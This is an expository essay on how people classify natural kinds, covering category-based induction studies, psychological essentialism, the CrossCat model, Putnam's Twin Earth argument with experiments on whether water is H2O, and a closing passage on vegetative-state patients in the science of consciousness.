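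*Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2008) describes how people's inferences about whales depended on the type of property. Participants were more willing to extend "a liver with two chambers that act as one" to whales from bears than from tuna, but more willing to extend the habit of travelling in a zigzag from tuna. They also extended anatomical properties to hawks more readily from sparrows than from tigers, but behavioural properties more readily from tigers, which also hunt.

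The same people used both groupings, whereas a vet would use one for a dolphin and an engineer would use the other. Their choices were sensible, because whales and bears inherited their livers from a common ancestor, and whales and tuna both have to move through water.

The experiment does not show how firmly people hold either grouping. Participants gave probabilities, whereas Gelman and Markman's children had to pick one of two answers. Heit (2000) cautions that researchers have generally assumed that such tasks draw on the same reasoning, without checking every result. In both experiments, however, the property affected the answers.

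### Fishermen and the food chain

Knowing more about animals gives people more groupings to choose from. In *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe Shafto and Coley's 2003 experiment comparing commercial fishermen with undergraduates. Participants saw pairs of sea creatures and learned that both had either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta". They then chose which other local sea creatures would have it.

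The students relied on taxonomic similarity whether theta was a property or a disease. The fishermen also relied on it when theta was a property. When it was a disease, they extended it to more creatures, especially those that eat the infected ones. They did not extend it more than average to the creatures that the infected ones eat. Similarity alone cannot explain this difference, because a herring is as similar to a shark as the shark is to the herring.

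Shafto and colleagues later built a model of such reasoning with two parts, a food web and a rule for how disease spreads along it. Each species has some chance of catching the disease from outside the web, and a further chance of catching it from each infected species it eats. Suppose the first chance is 10 per cent and the second is 60 per cent. Dolphins that eat infected herring then have a 36 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.4) of avoiding infection by both routes, and so a 64 per cent chance of catching the disease.

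The reverse inference, from dolphins to herring, is weaker. In 1,000 such cases, herring would be infected in 100, and dolphins in 64 of those. Dolphins would catch the disease from elsewhere in 90 of the other 900 cases. Of the 154 cases with infected dolphins, 64, or 42 per cent, would have infected herring. With these invented rates the model reproduces the asymmetry, although an infected predator is still some evidence that its prey is infected.

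The students may have had the same general idea about disease but not known which sea creatures eat which. Shafto and colleagues tested this by giving undergraduates food webs to reason about. The students' answers about diseases then fitted only the food-web model, and their answers about genes fitted only the taxonomic model. One of the webs included herring, tuna, dolphins, sharks and people. Of these animals, people are the dolphin's closest relatives, but dolphins and tuna both eat herring, which can matter more when tracing a disease.

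Coley and colleagues also report two studies of people who know their local species well. In the first, researchers asked whether a disease found in two similar species or one found in two dissimilar species was more likely to affect all the mammals in the area. American undergraduates chose the dissimilar pair 96 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who depend on local plants and animals. The Maya often talked about habitat, range and feeding. In the second study, which asked about trees, American tree experts showed no reliable preference for the dissimilar pair either, and 56 per cent of their explanations gave causal or ecological reasons. Culture therefore isn't needed to explain why the Maya differed from the students.

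The fishermen went back to taxonomic similarity when they were asked about an unnamed property instead of a disease. The Maya and the tree experts might have done the same, but both studies used questions about diseases, so neither shows that experts have stopped using taxonomy.

People may also use taxonomic similarity when they are short of time. In a related experiment, musicians and composers judged arguments such as "Bach and Beethoven use technique X, so Mozart does". One group could take its time, and rated arguments from similar or well-spread composers at 4.18 out of 7 and the rest at 3.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second group had to hurry, and its ratings of 4.24 and 3.02 did differ significantly. With only 11 experts in each group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

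### Belief in hidden essences

In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed an explanation for why a four-year-old would expect two fish that look quite different to breathe in the same way. Under their theory, psychological essentialism, people act as if each kind of thing has an essence, a hidden nature that makes its members what they are and causes their visible traits. People need not know what the essence is, so someone can be sure that something makes a tiger a tiger and leave it to biologists to find out what that is.

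This claim is about what people believe, so it could be true even though philosophical essentialism works badly for species such as fruit flies.

The best-known evidence comes from Frank Keil's stories about transformed animals. In one, doctors take a raccoon, dye its fur black with a white stripe, and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looks and smells like a skunk. Children of about five usually said it was now a skunk, while children of nine or ten usually said it was still a raccoon. When doctors turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder.

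Keil also asked children about an animal that looked exactly like a skunk but turned out to have a raccoon's heart and bones and raccoon parents. Gelman and Markman report that the youngest children still called it a skunk, and that children began to treat an animal's insides as important only at about seven or eight.

These results can be reconciled with the shark experiment, in which four-year-olds looked past appearances, because the tasks were different. Gelman and Markman told children which category the shark was in and asked only what they could infer from that. Keil asked children to decide what puts an animal in a category. A child can expect fish to have hidden things in common without knowing which ones make them fish, which is roughly what Medin and Ortony would predict.

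The evidence is against a strict version of the theory, in which the supposed essence alone determines whether something belongs to a kind. When the psychologist Lance Rips told adults about a birdlike creature that chemical waste had turned into something like an insect, they tended to judge that it was still a bird, though more similar to an insect. But when James Hampton and colleagues later used stories of this kind, many participants classified the creatures by their new appearance and behaviour. Experiments on the word "water" have also found that chemical composition does not settle what people call a liquid.

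A belief in essences does not explain every inference either. The fishermen presumably thought that a shark had its own nature, but they traced the disease through what the shark ate. In *Child categorization*, Gelman and Meyer (2010) favour a mixed account in which children's categories draw on everyday theories from an early age, but also on similarity and learned associations. This account fits the results better but makes fewer definite predictions.

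*Childhood essentialism* (2025) credits essentialist thinking with encouraging people to look behind misleading appearances for hidden structure, as scientists do. But the same habit also encourages people to treat categories such as "woman" and "Black" as deeply predictive of what an individual is like, and is associated with stereotyping and prejudice. Expecting hidden structure can help a child reason about sharks, but feeling sure that a category reflects such structure is poor evidence that it does.

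### Sorting the traits and the animals together

If people use several groupings, they need some way of learning them. They have to know which traits belong together before they can sort animals by those traits, but which traits belong together depends on how the animals are sorted. In *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization*, Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2011) propose a model called CrossCat, in which people work out both at the same time.

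The model starts from a table with a row for each animal and a column for each trait. An arrangement first divides the traits into groups, and then sorts all the animals into categories separately within each group. CrossCat scores each arrangement by multiplying three numbers:

```
score = probability of the division of traits
      × probability of each sorting of the animals
      × probability of the data, given the arrangement
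```

The first two numbers are higher when the classification is simpler, with few groups of traits and few categories of animals. The third is higher when the classification is more accurate, meaning that the animals in a category are alike in the traits in that group. The model treats traits as conditionally independent given the category, as Davis did with the traits of dolphins.

There are too many arrangements for a computer to check them all. It starts with one, tries moving an animal to another category or a trait to another group, and tends to keep changes that raise the score. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people search this way.

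A small invented table shows how the scoring works.

| Animal | Gives milk | Three bones in middle ear | Red blood cells lack nuclei | Lives in water | Streamlined | Fins or flippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cow | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Horse | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Tuna | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Herring | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
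| Lizard | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Suppose the model had to use one sorting for all six traits, and put the dolphin, cow and horse in one category and the tuna, herring and lizard in the other. This sorting fits the first three traits perfectly. On the other three, the dolphin differs from the cow and horse, and the lizard differs from the tuna and herring.

With the settings that Shafto and colleagues used, a category of three animals that agree on a trait contributes a factor of 0.375 to the score, and a category with one exception contributes about 0.042, a ninth as much. If two categories each have an exception, the trait is 9 × 9, or 81, times less probable than if neither had one. Three such traits together are 81 × 81 × 81, or about 530,000, times less probable.

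The model can avoid this penalty by sorting the animals separately for the last three traits, with the dolphin, tuna and herring in one category and the cow, horse and lizard in the other. Dividing the traits into these two groups is 60 times less probable beforehand than keeping them together, and the second sorting of the animals lowers the probability by a further factor of about 162. The combined reduction is a factor of about 9,700, much smaller than the penalty of 530,000, so the arrangement with two sortings is about 55 times more probable. It places the dolphin with the cow in one sorting and with the tuna in the other.

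A closer rival is a single sorting into four categories, with the cow and horse together, the tuna and herring together, and the dolphin and the lizard each alone. It fits all six traits without exception, and the arrangement with two sortings beats it by a factor of only 1.9. The two-sorting arrangement wins because its categories are larger, so there are fewer separate facts to explain for each trait. It is also more useful, because someone who learned something new about cows could apply that to dolphins, which they could not do if the dolphin had a category to itself.

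If there were 12 traits, with six dividing the animals in each of the same two ways, the factor would rise from 1.9 to about 24. But it would rise just as much if the extra six traits were the original six reworded, so CrossCat does not prevent double counting.

### Twenty-two animals and 106 traits

Shafto and colleagues ran the model on 22 animals and 106 traits, such as "has lungs" and "eats mice". When limited to one way of sorting, the model grouped the animals into mammals, birds, reptiles with amphibians, and invertebrates. These groups explained traits such as having lungs well, but explained others, such as being a carnivore, badly.

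CrossCat found three sortings. The first had the same four categories and covered 49 traits. The second covered 23 traits, including swimming, flying, hunting and being dangerous, and divided the animals roughly into land predators, aquatic predators, aerial predators and prey. The first sorting put bats with dolphins, while the second put them with eagles. The third covered the remaining 34 traits, which were of little use for dividing these animals, and put nearly all the animals together.

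The first two groups of traits do not neatly match internal structure and way of life. The first includes living in groups and eating mice, as well as having a womb. It also includes having flippers, which was one of the water traits in the invented table.

To compare the model with people, Shafto and colleagues asked 25 undergraduates at the University of Louisville to sort the names of the same animals on a screen. After each sorting, the students could make another if they thought it captured something new. The researchers checked how well different models predicted which pairs of animals people put together. Besides the model that produces a single sorting, they tested three that use only some of the traits at a time. They repeated the test with 13 musical instruments.

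| Model | Correlation for animals | Correlation for instruments |
|---|---|---|
| CrossCat | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| One sorting for all traits | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Random subsets of traits | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Subsets of similar traits | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Sort, then re-sort by badly explained traits | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The single sorting did much worse than CrossCat for animals. The gap was clearest for distantly related animals that live in similar ways and that people often group together, such as penguins and seals. This is good evidence that one taxonomy is not enough to describe how people sort animals.

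The case that people learn the traits and the categories together is weaker. A model that first picked out similar traits and then sorted by them did almost as well on this measure, although it too often grouped unlike animals, such as ostriches and frogs. The re-sorting model did as well as CrossCat on the animal pairs where the two disagreed most, but much worse on instruments. No other model did as well across all the tests, which is a reason to prefer CrossCat, but not a decisive one.

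The instructions may also have helped the students produce several sortings, because the experimenters first explained that people can sort foods into meats and grains or into breakfast and dinner foods. The experiment therefore shows that people can produce several sortings when invited to. The fishermen are better evidence that people use several without being asked, because nobody had told them to think about food chains.

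CrossCat helps show how one animal can belong to several well-supported classifications. The model keeps a sorting only if it accounts for enough traits to justify the added complexity, so it would not keep a group such as herring, dragonflies and asteroids. If it keeps a second sorting, the data contain patterns that the first one misses. A taxonomist's finding that dolphins belong with cows therefore does not show that an ecologist is wrong to group them with tuna.

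Some traits fit neither sorting by itself. Shafto and colleagues give the example of blubber, which an animal tends to have if it is a mammal and lives in water. CrossCat has to assign each trait to one group, so it cannot represent a trait that depends on both sortings. The researchers suggest a later version that could. The animals with blubber would then resemble a mixed kind.

The model also works from a fixed list of traits. A single person had judged which of the 106 traits each animal had, and the list included "is a mammal", "is a bird" and "is a reptile". The data therefore already contained part of the taxonomic sorting, though traits such as lungs and feathers also supported it. The list also included "is a fish" and "has gills", but the model put them among the traits of little use because none of the 22 animals was a fish.

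A whaler in 1818 would have supplied a different table, with many columns about blubber and few about the heart or the ear. CrossCat could also find the best arrangement of that table, but it could not identify the columns he had left out.

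## Water and the substance that only looks like it

The best-known argument for sorting things by internal structure alone is Putnam's thought experiment about an imaginary liquid. He devised it to show that people who have never heard of hydrogen can still use "water" as the name of a chemical compound. If he is right, a liquid with a different composition is not water, even if it looks, tastes and behaves like water.

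### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argues that two common assumptions cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, such as having particular beliefs and memories. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to.

He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where people speak English and nearly everything is as it is here. But the liquid that fills the lakes there, and that people call "water", has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from H₂O without a laboratory. The argument, which he repeated at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), runs as follows:

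1. In 1750 a typical English speaker on Earth, Oscar, has the same thoughts about what he calls "water" as his double on Twin Earth has about what he calls "water", because nobody on either planet knows what the liquid is made of.
2. Oscar's word applies to H₂O and not to XYZ, while his double's word applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
3. So two people can be in the same psychological state although their words apply to different things.
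4. If the meaning of a word determines what it applies to, the two men mean different things by "water", and meaning is not just a matter of psychological state.

The two men could not be exact copies, because more than half of a human body is water, but the first step of the argument requires only that they think alike.

The second step is the most open to question, because in 1750 "water" might have applied to any clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes, in which case both men's words covered both liquids. Putnam answers by imagining a speaker who explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is called water". She means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as this, and she would withdraw the explanation if the glass turned out to hold gin. Scientists may need a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. An English speaker who called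 XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been wrong, even though no one could have corrected him for another fifty years.

Putnam also points out that speakers rely on one another. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of one tree was the same as his idea of the other, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. He could use the word because other people knew the difference. The general view is called externalism. As Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, it holds that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what her words refer to.

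Externalism explains how two chemists with opposed theories of water can disagree about the same substance. If each used "water" for whatever fitted his own theory, they would be talking about different things.

But people do not always classify things by internal structure. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that stones sold as jade were two different minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite, but jewellers went on calling both jade.

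### Is water necessarily H₂O?

Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a name such as "Jupiter" is rigid, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "The largest planet in the solar system" is not rigid, because it would have referred to Saturn if Saturn had been larger. Kripke and Putnam both treat "water" as rigid. They would say that if Earth's lakes had always held XYZ, Earth would have had no water, rather than that water would have been XYZ. On their view water is necessarily H₂O, although chemists could find this out only by experiment.

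The philosopher Nathan Salmon set out the reasoning in steps. In any possible situation, something is water only if it is the same substance as this sample. This sample has the structure H₂O. To be the same substance is to have the same chemical structure. So all water, in any possible situation, has the structure H₂O.

The philosopher Jussi Haukioja notes that the claim about sameness can plausibly come from a theory of how words refer, and that chemists can determine the structure of the sample. But neither the theory nor the chemistry can establish that being the same substance consists in having the same structure. That claim is a separate essentialist premise, and philosophers who hold the causal theory generally agree that they need one like it.

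The Twin Earth argument depends on the same premise. Someone who thinks that two liquids are the same when they behave alike could accept everything Putnam says about pointing at a glass and still conclude that XYZ is water. The argument gives good reason to think that what a word applies to can depend on facts its users don't know. It shows that these must be facts about internal structure only if we already share Putnam's judgement that XYZ is not water.

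For a similar reason, Khalidi leaves this debate out of his account of kinds, because it is unclear what a theory of kind words implies about the kinds themselves. Putnam later backed away from Kripke's claims about necessity and essence too, as *Externalism without Essentialism* discusses.

*Varieties of the Manifest* examines another objection, from the philosopher Mark Johnston. He argues that if water is identical with H₂O, then so are ice and water vapour, which would absurdly make ice identical with vapour. He concludes that H₂O only makes up water, as a lump of matter makes up a statue. But ice is specifically H₂O in its solid state, so a defender of Putnam can accept that water is identical with H₂O and deny that ice is. This reply works for the sense of "water" that includes ice. In the narrower sense that excludes ice, whether a sample is water depends on its state as well as its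 composition.

### Which kind does the sample belong to?

Pointing at a sample raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, quote an example from Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny about the echidna, a spiny Australian animal. An echidna is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. If someone points at one and gives it a name, the name could stand for any of these four kinds. Defining the name as "whatever has the same nature as this" doesn't help, because the animal has the nature of all four.

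The problem would disappear if each thing belonged to only one natural kind. The philosopher Judith Crane, whom Scholz and Vosgerau discuss, points out that this would rule out most of the kinds scientists use. Some realists accept a weaker rule, that two kinds can share a member only if one includes the other. But the echidna's kinds are nested in this way, so the rule allows all four.

Using more samples can rule out kinds that are too narrow, but not kinds that are too wide. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), causal theorists hold that people fix what a word refers to when they first name something, and probably also when they later apply the word to other samples. Someone who applies a name to an echidna, a cow and a bat cannot mean only echidnas. But all three are vertebrates as well as mammals, and adding more mammals will never rule out vertebrates.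 To do that, speakers also need to say what the word does not apply to, or to intend the smallest kind that includes all their samples.

Whether whales are fish depends on which shared nature "fish" refers to. If it is ancestry, the New Yorkers of 1818 who called whales fish were right, because the smallest clade that includes a shark, a trout and a lungfish also includes whales, but they were wrong if it is having gills. The samples do not favour either answer, so speakers must have had some idea of which similarities counted. Putnam's speaker has such an idea too, since she says "this *liquid* is called water". If that description helps to fix what the word refers to, internal structure does not fix it alone.

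### What is in a glass of water

Chemists raise a more basic objection, that liquid water is not simply a collection of H₂O molecules. At room temperature, about two molecules in every billion have split by passing a hydrogen nucleus to a neighbour. This leaves charged particles, H₃O⁺ and OH⁻, which is why even pure water conducts a little electricity. Neighbouring molecules also attract one another through hydrogen bonds, which break and re-form within about a trillionth of a second. Without these bonds, water would probably be a gas at room temperature, as hydrogen sulphide is even though its molecules are heavier than water's.

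Putnam left some room for this when he wrote that "water" applies to "the set of all wholes consisting of H₂O molecules, or something like that". A defender can say that water is whatever forms when many H₂O molecules come together under ordinary conditions. This seems a good answer. It still sorts water by internal structure, though that structure is now more complicated and includes interactions among the parts.

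Heavy water is harder to classify. Its molecules contain deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. It looks like ordinary water, but it freezes at nearly 4 degrees Celsius, and a mouse that drinks nothing else will eventually die. Chemists count both liquids as water because both are oxides of hydrogen. They could have kept the word for the oxide of common hydrogen, since nearly all the water anyone had ever pointed to was made of it. This is the qua problem again, and knowing the exact structure of both liquids doesn't solve it.

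Everyday water also contains salts, dissolved gases and dirt. In *Water is not H2O*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg questions whether the ordinary kind and the chemical kind match as neatly as externalists have assumed. Their view that chemists can discover what the ordinary word applies to depends on some such match.

### Tea, salt water and psychology students

*Water Is Not H2O* (1994) reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates in which the psychologist Barbara Malt tested a strong version of psychological essentialism. She examined whether people decide which liquids to call water by how much H₂O they think the liquids contain.

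Participants thought that tea was 91 per cent H₂O and that salt water was only 83 per cent. If H₂O content alone determined what people call water, they would call tea water more readily than salt water, but they do not ordinarily call tea water. Both estimates were too low, since seawater is more than 96 per cent H₂O and tea more than 99 per cent. These errors do not affect Malt's argument, which is about what people believe and how they use the word "water".

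An essentialist can reply that tea is water with something in it, and that people say "tea" because it is more informative. Someone who orders water and gets tea has good reason to complain, but so does someone who orders meat for a dog and gets a lamb cutlet in mint sauce, even though the cutlet is meat. Malt's result therefore shows that H₂O content does not predict what people call a liquid, but it is weaker evidence about what they think the liquid is.

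### Asking people about Twin Earth

Twin Earth avoids this difficulty because XYZ has no other familiar name. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that people mostly don't deny that XYZ is water, although philosophers had long said they would.

In the first of their experiments, 600 people recruited online each read a story about a liquid, a metal or a population of animals whose internal structure differed from that of water, gold or tigers. In one version of the story it had all the visible properties of the real thing, and in the other it looked different too. Participants then chose one of three statements. For the liquid, the choices were that it is water, that it is not water, or that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". The table covers the 391 participants who correctly answered two questions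 about the story. The last column gives the share who chose the "two senses" statement when the thing also looked different.

| Looks just like | Two senses | Simply is | Simply is not | Two senses, when it looked different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% | 15% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% | 19% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% | 25% |

Only a quarter of those who read about the water-like liquid agreed with Putnam. The last column gives some idea of how attractive the long statement is in itself, since there is no obvious sense in which a liquid with neither the look nor the composition of water is water. Subtracting its figures leaves a large effect for gold and water but a much smaller one for tigers.

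A second group of 182 people rated the two halves of the long statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The 92 who read about things with a familiar appearance gave an average of 4.73 to the claim that "there's a sense in which" the thing is water (or gold, or a tiger) and 4.39 to the claim that it ultimately isn't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Tobia and colleagues then tested whether context matters, using 456 new participants. Some read that a university had to give its students water for a science practical, and others that a town banned unapproved home-made pools of water. There were similar rules for gold and tigers. People were more inclined to count the look-alike as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's. The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in their ratings.

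The last experiment used salmon genetically altered in a laboratory to grow all year round. People more readily agreed that the fish were salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about a science laboratory. The result held for both 150 people recruited online and 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so it does not seem to come from carelessness or lack of education.

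Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä ran three further experiments for *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019). They also found that people treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. But the judgements came in degrees, and people were more willing to apply a word the more closely a new sample resembled familiar ones. They say this is a problem for both traditional externalists and their traditional opponents.

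### Two senses, two conditions or a poor test

Tobia and colleagues favour the view that "water" has two related senses, one for anything with the right visible properties and one for anything with the right structure. Many words have related senses. "Book", for example, can mean a bound stack of paper or the work printed in it, so someone who owns three copies of *Moby-Dick* has three books in one sense and one in the other. On this view, people find Twin Earth puzzling because its liquid is one of the few that are water in only one sense.

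On a rival view, "water" has a single sense, and both composition and appearance count towards it. If both are strictly required, XYZ isn't water. If each only carries some weight, XYZ is a borderline case, as a man of five feet eleven is a borderline case of being tall. This fits the graded answers in *Reports from Twin Earth*, and it fits the middling averages of 4.73 and 4.39 better than two clear senses do. It can also explain why 54 per cent chose "two senses", because Tobia and colleagues did not offer "sort of water" as an answer, so anyone who thought the liquid was a borderline case had no better option. The view can also explain the effect of context, if context changes how much each condition counts.

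Graded answers are less decisive than they look, because an average can be graded even when nobody thinks that any sample is partly water. Suppose each of five samples is less like water than the last, and each of five people accepts samples up to a different point and firmly rejects the rest. The average will fall smoothly from one sample to the next. An earlier study by Corcoran, who wrote the Twin Earth stories that Tobia and colleagues used, gives some reason to worry about this. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, but individual answers tended to fall towards one end or the other.

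The answers may also reflect the test more than the meaning of the word. In the stories about look-alikes, participants read that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which invites them to treat it as unimportant outside science. The phrase "There's a sense in which" may also encourage loose talk. For example, there is a sense in which a hunter's wooden decoy is a duck, but nobody concludes that "duck" has a sense that covers carved wood. Tobia and colleagues reply that people accept similar statements about a mother who doesn't care about her children, without meaning that she is a mother only loosely speaking. This is plausible for mothers, but it doesn't show that people mean their answers about water in the same way.

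An externalist can add that ordinary speakers defer to experts, so their first reaction to a strange case is poor evidence of what their words refer to. This reply is less convincing. Participants read that scientists had put the liquid in a different category, so they could have deferred to the experts, but most still would not say simply that it wasn't water.

Several experiments could separate these views. One would put the decoy duck and the man of five feet eleven into the long statement. If people accept it for the decoy, the wording picks up loose talk, and if they accept it for the man, it picks up borderline cases. Tobia and colleagues suggest the test with the man. Another experiment would add "sort of water" to the possible answers and ask each person about a series of samples, to see whether individuals give graded answers or switch. A third would describe two people who disagree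 about whether XYZ is water. If the word has two senses, participants should say that both could be right. Researchers could also ask people to retell the story in their own words, and note which word they use for the liquid when nobody has asked them to classify it.

The results so far are good evidence that ordinary speakers do not go by composition alone. They don't settle whether "water" has one sense or two. I think one sense is slightly more likely, because agreement with both halves of the long statement was so weak, but an experiment with better answer choices could easily reverse that.

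### The three readings of "fish"

Suppose "fish" had two senses in 1818, one for animals that live and swim like fish and one for animals with the internal structure of fish. Mitchill and the whalemen could then both have been right, and the jury only had to decide which sense the legislature had used. The participants who read about the town's rule on pools had a similar task and tended to go by appearance, which was sensible because a child can drown in XYZ as easily as in water. A law that sets the purity of gold coins would probably lead people to go by internal structure instead. The effect seems to depend on the purpose of a rule, not on whether it is a law. The purpose of the New York statute was to protect buyers of oil.

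The two-sense view fits today's usage less well. If the older sense of "fish" had survived, most people should agree that a whale is in a sense a fish. Dupré, who rejects Putnam's view for everyday animal words, thinks nearly all educated speakers would not agree. He may be right, but people also refuse to call tomatoes vegetables until someone asks more carefully. In a study by Edouard Machery and Selja Seppälä, some participants agreed both that tomatoes are vegetables "in a sense" and that in a sense they are not.

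If "fish" has one sense with several conditions, a whale meets some of them but not others. In *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, Hampton and colleagues varied three things in descriptions of plants and creatures: how they looked and behaved, an inner biological function, and how their offspring looked and behaved. All three had similarly strong effects on how people classified the plants and creatures. A whale looks and swims rather like a fish, and so does its calf, but it breathes with lungs. A New Yorker who gave the three about equal weight could reasonably have called it a fish, while one who had heard Mitchill on lungs and milk might have given more weight to its internal biology. On this view, the word need not have changed its meaning when people stopped calling whales fish; they may only have changed how much each condition counted, although a large enough change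 in weight is hard to tell from a change of meaning.

The doubts about testing also apply to the trial. Lawyers asked the whalemen whether a whale is a fish, a question that may reveal a witness's opinion about a word more than his use of it. The reports of returning ships, which gave the catch as a number of fish, are better evidence because the people who wrote them were counting whales and had no stake in the argument. These reports show that whaling people used "fish" for whales in their ordinary work, but not whether the same people would have kept the word after seeing a whale's lungs.

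## Consciousness judged by behaviour and by mechanism

People agree fairly well about the clear cases of consciousness, but nobody knows what mechanism those cases share. With water, chemists know the composition, and the argument is over whether that composition determines what the word "water" applies to.

Consciousness here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like, from its own point of view, to be that being. People normally recognise consciousness in others from their speech and behaviour. These signs are missing in someone who cannot speak or move, and they may be misleading in a machine that speaks fluently.

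Shea and Bayne (2010), in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, propose treating consciousness as a natural kind that people have so far known only by its outward signs. If it is a natural kind, scientists should be able to find more signs of it, and eventually the mechanism that produces them all.

### From jaundice to a virus

Their model is the history of hepatitis, which Bayne and Shea tell at more length in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever and an examination of the abdomen. They then noticed that some cases came in outbreaks, suggesting contaminated food or water, while others took longer to appear and had no obvious chain of infection. Researchers looked for causes and found several viruses. Doctors still use the old symptoms as a rough guide, but a test for the virus can override them.

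Applied to consciousness, the method has five steps:

1. Start with the ordinary signs, such as describing what one sees, acting deliberately and remembering events later.
2. Look for other signs that come and go with these in people whose state is not in dispute.
3. Check that the signs form a cluster, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict and that finding some is a good reason to expect the rest.
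4. Look for the mechanism that best explains the cluster.
5. Use that mechanism to correct the signs, including the ordinary ones.

The third step tests projectibility. The fourth treats consciousness as a latent variable, much as Davis treated the DNA of a dolphin seen from a boat. Shea and Bayne would accept one of Boyd's property clusters and don't require a microscopic essence.

One new sign of consciousness comes from experiments in which a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye. After enough repetitions, the tone alone makes people blink. They learn this without noticing the connection if the puff comes while the tone is still sounding, but if there is a short gap between the two, they seem to learn it only if they have noticed the connection. Blinking takes no speech or deliberate movement, so doctors can try this on patients who can do neither. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues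 found learning across the gap in some unresponsive patients but not in volunteers under a general anaesthetic.

Bayne and Shea prefer their method to two simpler ones. The first accepts a new test whenever it agrees with the ordinary signs, so the test could never show that those signs were wrong. The second derives a test from a theory of consciousness, but no theory has wide support, and the evidence for each theory already depends on some way of telling who is conscious.

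### Imagining tennis in a scanner

Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but they show no sign of awareness, purpose or understanding when examined at the bedside. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a car accident. They played her recorded instructions to imagine playing tennis or visiting the rooms of her home, each followed 30 seconds later by an instruction to relax.

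The tennis instruction raised activity in a region involved in planning movement, and the house instruction raised it in regions involved in finding one's way. The team could not distinguish her responses from those of 34 healthy volunteers, and concluded that she was "beyond any doubt" aware of herself and her surroundings.

The French neurologist Lionel Naccache was not convinced. He held that scientists establish consciousness in humans through people's reports of their own mental states, and she had made none. Shea and Bayne agree, but point out that most people think babies are conscious even though babies can't report anything. Shea and Bayne rely instead on the evidence that she was acting on purpose.

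Her brain activity lasted the full 30 seconds, whereas the unconscious effects of a word usually fade within a second. This suggests that the words did not set off the activity automatically. Owen's team also played the sentence "The man played tennis" to a healthy volunteer, whose movement-planning region did not respond. However, this was only one volunteer, and Shea and Bayne concede that timing may be different in a damaged brain. They call the evidence "fairly strong", which seems about right.

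Naccache also asked why a woman who could form intentions never moved, since her motor pathways seemed undamaged. Shea and Bayne answer that many such patients have wasted muscles and damaged nerves. She may also have lost the ability to start an action unprompted while still being able to respond to instructions, as happens to some extent in Parkinson's disease.

A later study obtained the kind of reports Naccache demanded, at least from one patient. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues scanned 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity on request. One answered six yes-or-no questions about his life, five of them correctly, by imagining tennis for one answer and a familiar place for the other. Even so, *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state* questions whether such results show the kind of consciousness that would give a patient the moral status conscious beings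 usually have.

In the largest study so far, published in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues asked 353 patients with brain injuries at six centres in North America and Europe to imagine actions such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. They recorded the responses with brain scans, scalp electrodes, or both.

| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed instructions according to brain activity |
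|---|---|---|
| None visible | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

None of the 241 patients could follow a command when judged by their behaviour, but a quarter of them could when judged by their brain activity. Some of the 241 were not in a vegetative state, because they showed other signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

The second row shows that a negative result is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. The test missed 69 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow them, perhaps because holding an image in mind for that long is tiring or because some of them fell asleep. Suppose it misses the same share of patients whose ability is hidden, and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those who have no such ability. A doctor who initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that a patient can follow commands should then raise that estimate to about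 88 per cent after a positive result, but lower it only to about 39 per cent after a negative one.

These tests still judge patients by how they interact, much as the older tests did. The scanner shows whether the patient does as asked, which would otherwise be judged from the patient's movements. A conscious patient who can no longer understand speech would fail.

### Tests that need no instructions

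Measuring how the brain responds comes closer to judging consciousness by mechanism. Shea and Bayne describe a test that uses sentences such as "The creak came from a beam in the ceiling", in which a listener is likely to hear "creek" at first. Healthy people's language areas are more active when they hear such sentences than when they hear unambiguous ones, but moderate sedation removes the difference. Three of 17 vegetative patients showed the difference.

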